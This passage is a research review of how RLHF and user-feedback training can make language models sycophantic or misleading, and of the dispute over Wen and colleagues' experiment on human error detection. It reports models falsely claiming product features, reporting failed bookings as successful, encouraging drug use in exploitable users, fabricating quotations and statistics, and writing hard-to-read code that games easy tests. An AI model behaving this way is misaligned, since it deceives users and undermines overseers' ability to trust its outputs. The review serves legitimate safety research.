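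They also checked whether these scores predict the effect of optimisation. On prompts where sycophancy scored higher, picking the best-scoring of several new responses produced more sycophancy, and the effect grew with the number of responses to choose from. On the other prompts, it produced less. Both results support the theory. The reward favoured the truth on most prompts, but a model that had gone through full RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than the version before it. All of these measurements concern reward models and their effects, and none tested whether people could find errors.

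Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because she shares the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, they conjecture, sycophancy should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, since the rater then has the same misconceptions as the user. They have not tested this.

### Satisfied customers and false claims

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect of training on a model's honesty. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for the truth. In the main experiment, a shopping assistant, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8b, can see product features that are hidden from the customer. The customer asks for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that a product had the feature.

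| What the assistant's information showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common. Before RLHF, about 73% of the assistant's positive claims were about products it could see had the feature. Afterwards the figure was 39%, not far above the 33% expected if it made the claim every time. Its internal probabilities, measured separately, suggest that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than become much more confused about them.

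RLHF also increased several kinds of misleading language, including *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Satisfaction rose at the same time, and more than 80% of responses received the top rating.

The feedback that trained these models came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model that played the customer and judged the service, rather than from people. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. Its labels matched the majority view of human participants in 70% to 90% of cases, though the participants often disagreed with one another. The experiment measured false claims, style and satisfaction, but not whether evaluators could detect the errors. Llama-3.1-70B may also be easier or harder to please with a false claim than a careful person would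 be.

The models came from an earlier project that did include a test with people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 200 participants to shop with the help of one of two trained assistants. One assistant had learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase turned out. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, learned whether the product met their needs, and then rated their satisfaction again.

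| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

On the benefit scale, buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. People who used the first assistant therefore ended up slightly worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Yet their first ratings were about as high as those of people who used the second assistant. Anyone who trained a model on those first ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

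This is good evidence that approval can fail to reflect serious errors. But the participants could not have caught the false claims by reading more carefully, because they could not see the product details. The evaluator in Lang and colleagues' theory has the same limitation. The study also had no group that used an untrained assistant, so it compares two kinds of training and does not show how much RLHF itself added to people's losses.

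### Training on users' own feedback

Developers can also train models on ordinary users' reactions, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat window. This feedback is free and plentiful, but users may give it before they discover a mistake. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a version of Llama-3-8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely, on the simulated users' reactions.

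In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to respond badly when told about the error. During training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden error message, except that here the assistant writes the false report itself.

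Another scenario involved users who talked to the assistant as they would to a therapist and wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use. In one version, only 2% of these users were gullible and would reward that encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise them from details in their background and encouraged them, while it gave the others appropriate advice. The tiny average gain in approval across all users did not prevent this, because a model that can tell cases apart can use a tactic only where it increases approval.

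The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, the results show what training can do with exploitable feedback, but do not measure how exploitable real people are or how well anyone would detect the false claims.

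Feedback from real users contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

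In a more detailed account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new reward to see whether the problem went away.

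OpenAI's checks before the release had a similar weakness to the training. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had reacted well. Approval had already helped shape the model in training, so it was a poor check on whether the model was ready.

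OpenAI was describing agreeableness and users' liking for it, and its account has no figures on wrong answers or how many of them users accepted. The account shows that a large company's approval signals can reward a trait its own experts distrust, but an agreeable answer differs from a convincing wrong answer. Many users noticed the flattery within days, and people would be less likely to notice a well-argued factual mistake that quickly.

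### Behaviour at different stages of training

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which stage of training produces sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, they tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had also learned from example answers or from people's preferences.

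Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected, but every version with further training sometimes changed its answer. When the user named a different answer, most of these later versions dropped answers they had been confident in as often as answers they had been unsure of. A user who tests an answer by objecting to it would therefore learn little from whether the model changes it.

The pattern doesn't show that human approval is the cause, because some of the later versions had learned only from example answers. Yao and colleagues also distinguish giving in to an objection from a second form of sycophancy, which has a different origin. Earlier researchers had found sycophancy in models with no preference training. The measurements cover what models do when people push back, but not whether people notice.

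In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed methods for measuring sycophancy and found that researchers do not evaluate how people perceive it. A model can become more flattering or more evasive without its errors becoming harder to find. Wen and co-authors tested directly whether RLHF makes errors harder to detect.

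## The experiment on RLHF and human error detection, and the dispute over it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers that models gave before and after RLHF training. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers afterward. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. Later that year, three other researchers showed that the models had been trained without information they needed to answer correctly, so it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF has the same effect.

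### True, human and training rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an answer. The *true reward* is whether the answer is correct. The *human reward* is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The *training reward* is an automatic substitute for human judgement, usually a reward model.

As the previous section showed, reward models can share raters' weaknesses. But a language model that learns to exploit a reward model may still fail to persuade people. Its training doesn't include the evaluators' judgments, so it may find a trick that works only on the training reward. In one earlier experiment, researchers rewarded a model for writing summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, and it learned to write barely readable summaries that any reader could reject.

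Wen and colleagues use the term *unintended sophistry* ("U-Sophistry" in the paper) for the more worrying case, in which RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people without any developer intending it. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers tell or train a model to mislead.

### How they trained the models

The story questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (somewhat under 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

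The researchers used two small models. For the stories, they trained Meta's Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments. For the programs, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 correct solutions. They then applied RLHF to these initial models with a common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation.

They trained the story model in two separate runs, one with a task-specific reward model and one with a general reward model. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Other researchers had collected those judgements for a study of AI debate. The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own requests.

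No large collection of human judgements existed for the programs, so the researchers wrote a rule to score them. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by running simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between evaluators' judgements and true correctness (0.49). The rule therefore approximated a hurried programmer's judgement fairly well, but this run used no human feedback directly.

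### How people checked the answers

Thirty-five people from the freelance website Upwork judged the story answers. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for the stories and 20 for the programs, but after a practice round they dismissed those who did very badly, agreed blindly with the model, worked carelessly or cheated. The remaining evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters.

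For each story question, an evaluator saw the full story, the two options and the model's choice and argument, and had three minutes to decide. At 250 words a minute, that is enough to read about a fifth of the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could run each program on their own inputs. A correct judgement earned $3 instead of $1.50 on the stories, and up to $9 on the programs. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the initial or the trained model, and none saw the same question twice.

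They stated their confidence that the answer was right as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Confidence above 50% counted as accepting the answer. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task, with changes in percentage points.

| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs, two-test rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Little change | −1.8 | Little change |
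| Evaluation error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong-answer acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluation error is the share of judgements that were wrong. After the language model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

These figures also reveal where the extra approval came from. Approval includes right and wrong answers that evaluators accepted, while evaluation error includes wrong answers they accepted and right answers they rejected. If A is approval, E is evaluation error and C is correctness, then

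share of answers that are right and accepted = (A − E + C) / 2

With the general reward model, this share changed by (9.4 − 7.4 − 1.8) / 2, or 0.1 points. The other 9.3 points of extra approval came from wrong answers. If correctness on the programs did not change, all of the extra approval there also came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, the same assumption implies that evaluators accepted fewer right answers (by about 5 points) and more wrong ones (by about 11). A greater willingness to accept answers would have raised acceptance of both, so the evaluators must have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

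### Comparing errors on the same questions

The share of wrong answers that people accepted could have risen just because training removed the obvious errors. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated this share only for questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong, about 100 in each comparison.

The story questions had only two options, so when both models were wrong, they had chosen the same option and only their arguments differed. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore measures how much more convincing the trained model's argument was for the same wrong answer. The comparison is less direct for the programs, because two wrong programs for the same problem can contain different mistakes, and one mistake may be harder to find than the other.

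Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% on the programs, so a few gullible evaluators do not explain the results. The average rise was significant each time (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049). These tests allow for differences between evaluators but not between training runs, and a second run with the same reward might have produced a model that behaved differently.

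Evaluators did not seem to try less hard with the trained models. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. On the stories, people used the full three minutes for both models, but this is weaker evidence of equal effort because the time limit would have hidden any difference. Evaluators also became more certain of their mistakes, more often giving wrong story answers 100% confidence and wrong programs 75%.

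For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained other models on the true reward, which was given only for correct answers, and had evaluators judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the imitation rewards. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors more convincing.

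The comparison is harder to interpret for the stories than for the programs. The true reward depended only on which option the story model chose, so training gave it no incentive to improve its arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure, which counted as rejecting the answer. Fewer evaluators accepted the wrong answers, but this may be because the arguments were poor for right and wrong answers alike. On the programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

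### A misleading argument and a misleading program

One story question was about redirecting funds in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The right answer was that this could improve publications overall, but both models answered that it would increase publishers' funds. The initial model argued vaguely that publishers could use the money they would have made from subscriptions for other activities. The trained model presented what looked like quotations from the article, with named researchers and precise figures, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. According to Wen and colleagues, it had made up this evidence. An evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics.

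The figures would not support the answer even if they were genuine, because a gain for a national economy is not income for publishers. An evaluator could have noticed this without searching the story.

Both models invented evidence, but the initial model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The initial model also contradicted itself more often, for example by defending one option and then the other. Participants in Si and colleagues' fact-checking study had relied on such contradictions to catch ChatGPT's mistakes, and evaluators had this clue less often with the trained model.

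In one programming problem, a program receives a list of 1s and −1s and a series of position ranges. For each range, it must determine whether rearranging the list could make the numbers in that range add up to zero. The initial model put its faulty check in a short separate function, where evaluators could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops with no separate functions. The evaluator couldn't easily follow the logic and relied instead on test inputs, all of which the program passed. Although the trained model's program was more convincing, it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the initial model's program.

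The trained model's wrong programs had fewer functions and more complicated branching than the initial model's. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These traits are consistent with the training reward, which depended on two easy tests and not on readability.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the errors automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had trained a model to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, and a similar probe had detected those programs almost perfectly (99.3% on a scale where 50% is chance). On the models from this experiment, the probe did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately built deception may therefore miss errors that arise in other ways.

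### What the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally planned to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They began by repeating the training with the original code, and report their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025).

At first, the replication's results matched the original. With the general reward model, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the replication's trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the initial model that Wen and colleagues had released answered B to 88.5% of questions, which its developers had not known.

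The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened and full versions. It judged that the shortened version had too little information to settle the answer for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 92% to 95% of the questions correctly when it had the full stories.

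The reward model received only the question, the two options and the language model's answer and argument. Without the story, it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific reward model was also trained on human judgements without the stories as input. The people who made those judgements had not seen the whole text either, but they had help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

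A language model trained this way has little chance of raising its reward by answering correctly more often. It can guess, or always choose the same letter, and still raise its reward by writing arguments that sound good. One would expect such training to produce fabricated quotations like those Wen and colleagues observed.

Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither omission. An appendix table does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but the table also leaves the story out of the language model's inputs, so few readers would have concluded that anything was missing.

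The comparison models trained on the true reward complicate this criticism a little. Their correctness rose, so if Wen and colleagues used the same shortened stories in that run, the language model had some room to become more accurate. But the reward models in the main runs could hardly have rewarded greater accuracy, because they could not check an answer against the story.

### Repeating the training with the full story

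Chandna and colleagues then changed the set-up and trained again with a general reward model. They gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which could read longer texts. They also had the model write its reasoning before its answer, whereas in the original experiment it had answered first and argued afterwards. Finally, they rewrote the reward model's instructions, telling it to distrust any quotation that did not match the story exactly.

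With all these changes, accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The new model also learned to choose A and B about equally often.

Several things had changed at once, so the researchers repeated the experiment with one change reversed to see what it had contributed, a method called ablation. They kept the newer model, the reasoning and the new instructions, but again shortened the stories for the language model and hid them from the reward model.

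| Run | Language model | Access to the story | Reasons before answering | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original | Llama 2 | Shortened for the language model, none for the reward model | No | Slightly lower than before | Yes |
| All changes | Llama 3.1 | Full for both | Yes | 72% | No |
| Ablation | Llama 3.1 | Shortened for the language model, none for the reward model | Yes | Near chance | No |

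The last two runs differ only in access to the story, so the full story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. This is good evidence that RLHF can make a model much more accurate on this task when both models have the information they need.

The ablation gives less support to another of the audit's conclusions, that the missing story information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking in the original experiment. The ablation also left out that information, but accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model, the reasoning or the new instructions must therefore have contributed to the different result. Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately, partly because each run with full stories took eight powerful graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever of these changes made the difference, which seems right.

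They also define reward hacking narrowly, as a rise in training reward accompanied by a fall in accuracy. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance has also failed to learn the task, and may have learned to sound more convincing. In the original experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the main finding was the change in human judgements. The ablation doesn't establish whether that change would have disappeared, because nobody showed its answers to people.

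The audit found milder problems in the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off the problem description given to the model in roughly a third of cases. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

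### The reply on intent and realism

Wen and colleagues defend the word "unintended" in a reply that appears in the December 2025 version but not in the version ICLR published in 2026. They say they deliberately built flaws into the reward models to imitate flawed human supervision, but never instructed the language model to deceive, showed it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving people. They describe the trained model as a model organism, a system that researchers create with a particular fault to study it. They also concede that intentionality is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

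They say the setup is realistic because popular training software commonly shortens long texts, and many companies lack the computing power to avoid this, even if the largest laboratories can. They withheld the story from the reward model because real raters with little time can't check a long source for every answer.

Their point about instructions is fair, since nobody told the model to invent statistics, whereas in other experiments researchers ordered a model to defend a wrong answer. But the dispute is mainly about what developers should expect from ordinary training. The paper said it studied "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted itself with work that used rewards designed for a model to exploit. A reward model that doesn't receive the text it needs is hard to describe as standard, and calling the experiment a model organism places it closer to the work the paper had criticised.

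The argument about realism is stronger for some settings than others. A rater in a hurry can still look up a suspicious quotation, which is impossible for a reward model without the story. Developers who shorten long texts would also normally try to keep enough of them to answer the question. But people sometimes rate claims whose sources they can't see, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study who had no access to the product details. The experiment may be quite a good model of that situation.

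### How much of the finding survives

The audit seriously weakens the claim that a standard RLHF process makes errors harder for people to detect. It also means the 24-point rises on the story questions are a poor estimate of what happens in ordinary systems. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in products that learned from users' reactions. But they doubt whether this experiment shows how strongly training on paid raters' judgements has that effect.

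The critics did not test the human judgements or find a fault in how Wen and colleagues collected them. The evaluators had the full story and a reason to be accurate, and they still accepted the same wrong option far more often when the trained model argued for it. The experiment therefore remains good evidence that a model can learn to mislead fairly careful people without being told to, if it is rewarded for how plausible an argument sounds and not for whether it is true.

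The task-specific reward model is also untested. Chandna and colleagues expect it to have the same problem, since it was not given the stories at any stage. They are probably right, but they have not retrained a language model with a corrected reward model.

The audit seems to weaken the programming result less, because most problem descriptions were complete. The result's weakness is that the experiment rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which developers who have 34 tests for a problem would not normally do. The result is more relevant to problems with no ready-made tests, where a developer has to rely on people who try a few simple inputs.

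The improved story model still answered 28% of the questions wrongly, and nobody has measured whether people would accept those wrong answers more or less often than the initial model's errors. In the approval formula from the previous section, higher accuracy reduces the gain from convincing errors but does not remove it.

### How later researchers have used the result

Before the audit, other researchers treated the experiment as evidence about standard RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and 1.8-point drop in correctness as a "performance illusion" built into standard RLHF.

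*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, appeared almost a year after the audit and still calls the experiment its closest predecessor. It also relies on the failure of the experiment's probe. It committed in advance to concluding, if its own probe did no better than chance, that probes transfer poorly between tasks, not that the model lacks any internal sign of fabrication. The audit does not contradict the probe result, which was measured on particular models, but it does make those models a less certain guide to how ordinary ones behave.

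No one appears to have repeated the human part of the experiment. The closest later work replaces people with AI judges. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a language model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, then used those verdicts to train it. After training, the judge accepted 94% of all answers, up from 72%, and 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. The share of answers that were correct stayed at about 20%.

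Zhou gave the original, unchanged judge a sample of the trained model's errors. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the earlier errors, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. Judges from other companies also accepted more of the new errors, with Google's Gemma rising from 76% to 92% and Meta's Llama from 48% to 57%. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on true correctness did not have this effect. Judges' scores did not rise significantly, and accuracy improved by about 3 points.

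These results also support part of the audit. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When a model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, its judge overestimated its accuracy by only about 9 points after training. On a set of factual questions where the model started at 89%, the judge did not overestimate its accuracy. The overestimate cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 72% of the time can appear at most 28 points more accurate than it is.

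However, the judge can miss many of the remaining errors even when its overestimate is small. In the 84% setting, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training. AI judges may also have different weaknesses from people, so the study shows that the mechanism can work but not how strongly it affects human evaluators.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive replication would give the language model, the reward model and the human evaluators the same full sources, and train the reward model on judgments from people who could also see them. Other runs should withhold the sources from the reward model, the language model, or both. If errors became more convincing only in those runs, missing information would be the cause. If the effect also appeared with full information, the original claim would have much better support. The replication should also separately vary whether the language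 model reasons before answering, since the ablation suggests that this or the newer model mattered.

Each condition needs several training runs, because a single run can produce a model with an odd pattern, such as always answering B. In each condition, people should judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them, some with a few minutes and others with no time limit. An effect that disappears with enough time would matter less for high-stakes decisions than one that persists.

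Researchers should show evaluators wrong answers that both the initial and trained models gave, along with one model's argument or the other's, and show another group the same answers with no argument. Wen and colleagues had no group that saw answers without arguments, so their experiment shows that the trained model's arguments misled people more than the initial model's did, but not how either compares with showing the answer alone. Researchers should also report how often evaluators accept right answers.

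The experiment would have to be much larger than the original. About 65 independent judgements of each model's wrong answers would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one from 41% to 65%. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% would take about 390 judgements of each. Better training also leaves fewer errors to study. If the trained model is right 72% of the time, both models can be wrong on at most 28% of questions. If the initial model is right 49% of the time and the two models' errors are unrelated, both would be wrong on only about 14%, so collecting 390 such questions would take roughly 2,700 questions.

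## Experiments on ways to help people catch wrong answers

An evaluator can catch every wrong answer by rejecting everything. To judge a method for exposing errors, we therefore need two numbers: how many more wrong answers people reject with it, and how many right answers they lose. Suppose an AI is right with probability p, and the method raises the rejection of wrong answers by g points and lowers the acceptance of right ones by l points. People then make more correct decisions only if

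(1 − p)·g > p·l

If the AI is right 80% of the time, a method that makes people reject one more percentage point of its right answers must make them reject over four more points of its wrong answers to reduce total mistakes. A missed error may do more harm than a wrongful rejection. If it does k times as much harm, the method reduces total harm when people reject over 4/k more points of the wrong answers.

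### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the correct ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended removing the one with the next most carbohydrate.

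In the ordinary display, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so a careful person could have noticed that one was missing. Under cognitive forcing, people saw the same material, but only after making their own choice, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

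| | No AI | Ordinary display | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing made people follow fewer wrong recommendations (p = 0.003), but they still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works best. On the full decision, which included the replacement, forcing did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI's wrong answers (26% compared with 30%).

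Buçinca and colleagues do not report people's accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right, but it can be calculated from the table. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the others must have been about 72% with the ordinary display and 67% with forcing. Overall accuracy hardly changed because people gained 19 points on the questions the AI got wrong but lost about 5 points on the questions it got right, and there were three times as many of those.

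It is less certain that the forcing designs take more effort or make people like the system less. People rated these designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult, and did not rate them significantly lower on trust or liking. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less, but they may have disliked it because they had noticed its mistakes.

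The benefit may also depend on whether a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the full decision from 2% to 11% among people who do. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove.

### Warnings and marks of uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to the advice itself. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult LSAT questions and to estimate how many beans were in each of two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was wrong half the time.

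A control group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a standing reminder to verify it. A third group saw advice with pink and red highlighting on words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability. A fourth group read advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT decisions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

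| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Colouring the uncertain words mostly made people warier. They rejected wrong advice 18 percentage points more often and followed right advice 14 points less often, though the second change was not significant (p = 0.1). If these estimates are correct and the AI were right in 80% of such disagreements, people would make about 8 points fewer correct decisions. The colouring would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least three times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

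The reminder was the only change that improved both figures, and Bo and colleagues found that it significantly improved the balance between them (p = 0.04). This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, so it gave no clue about which ones were wrong. The reminder may have prompted people to look again at a problem they could solve. But there were only two LSAT questions and about 170 relevant decisions in each group, so the result could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues suspect that people would learn to ignore the reminder over time.

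None of the changes improved this balance when people estimated the number of beans. People in the group with the unstated answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as accepting it, they rejected more of the bad advice than the control group (43% compared with 15%) but also followed less of the good advice (67% compared with 91%). Their d′ was about the same (0.26 compared with 0.30), so they were more reluctant to use the advice but no better at judging it.

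### Putting the evidence within reach

Reminding people to verify an answer helps little if they have nothing to verify it with. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage, and two source documents that people could open on the same page. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

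One group saw no further explanation, a second saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

The differences between groups were not significant, and d′ was close to 1.0 in all three. People given explanations read less. In those two groups, 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% in the group without explanations, but they did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts.

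Warren and colleagues conclude that people could evaluate the verdicts successfully, whatever explanation they saw, because they had access to evidence. That is plausible, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show what the documents contributed. Rejecting a verdict was also easy, since people did so by asking for more research rather than committing to the opposite answer.

The design seems to have got people to read the evidence. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. But people can read evidence and still misjudge it. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, figures made up by the trained model took advantage of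 the same habit.

### Two advocates instead of one

An evaluator who can't read the sources might still learn what they contain if two AIs argue over them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues used. The judges saw a question and two possible answers but not the story, which the AI advocates had read.

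In one condition, a single advocate argued for an answer that was right half the time. In the other, two advocates argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could attack each other's claims. Both conditions had a total limit of 900 words, so the debates did not contain more material. The judges included people and language models.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No advocate | 60% | 48% |
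| One advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Two advocates | 88% | 76% |

With two advocates, the human judges were almost as accurate as people in an earlier study who could read the story (89%). Because the single advocate was wrong half the time, judges could not raise their accuracy just by becoming more or less trusting. Their 78% accuracy with one advocate corresponds to a discernment of 56 points. The experiment probably overstates the advantage of debate over an ordinary assistant, because judges did worst when the single advocate was wrong, and a real assistant would usually be wrong less often.

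Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the human judges' mistakes. When the judge heard from only one advocate, the most common problem, in 74% of mistakes, was that the judge failed to get the key evidence out of an advocate defending the wrong answer. The advocate quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would refute it. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and got none couldn't tell whether the advocate was hiding it or there was none. In a debate, a second advocate argues for the other answer and so has a reason to quote the missing passage.

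The method depended on verified quotations. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked the exact matches, and the judges knew to trust only those. Model judges were less accurate with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations, but they were most accurate with the quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations therefore made them more likely to choose the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, an advocate could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct.

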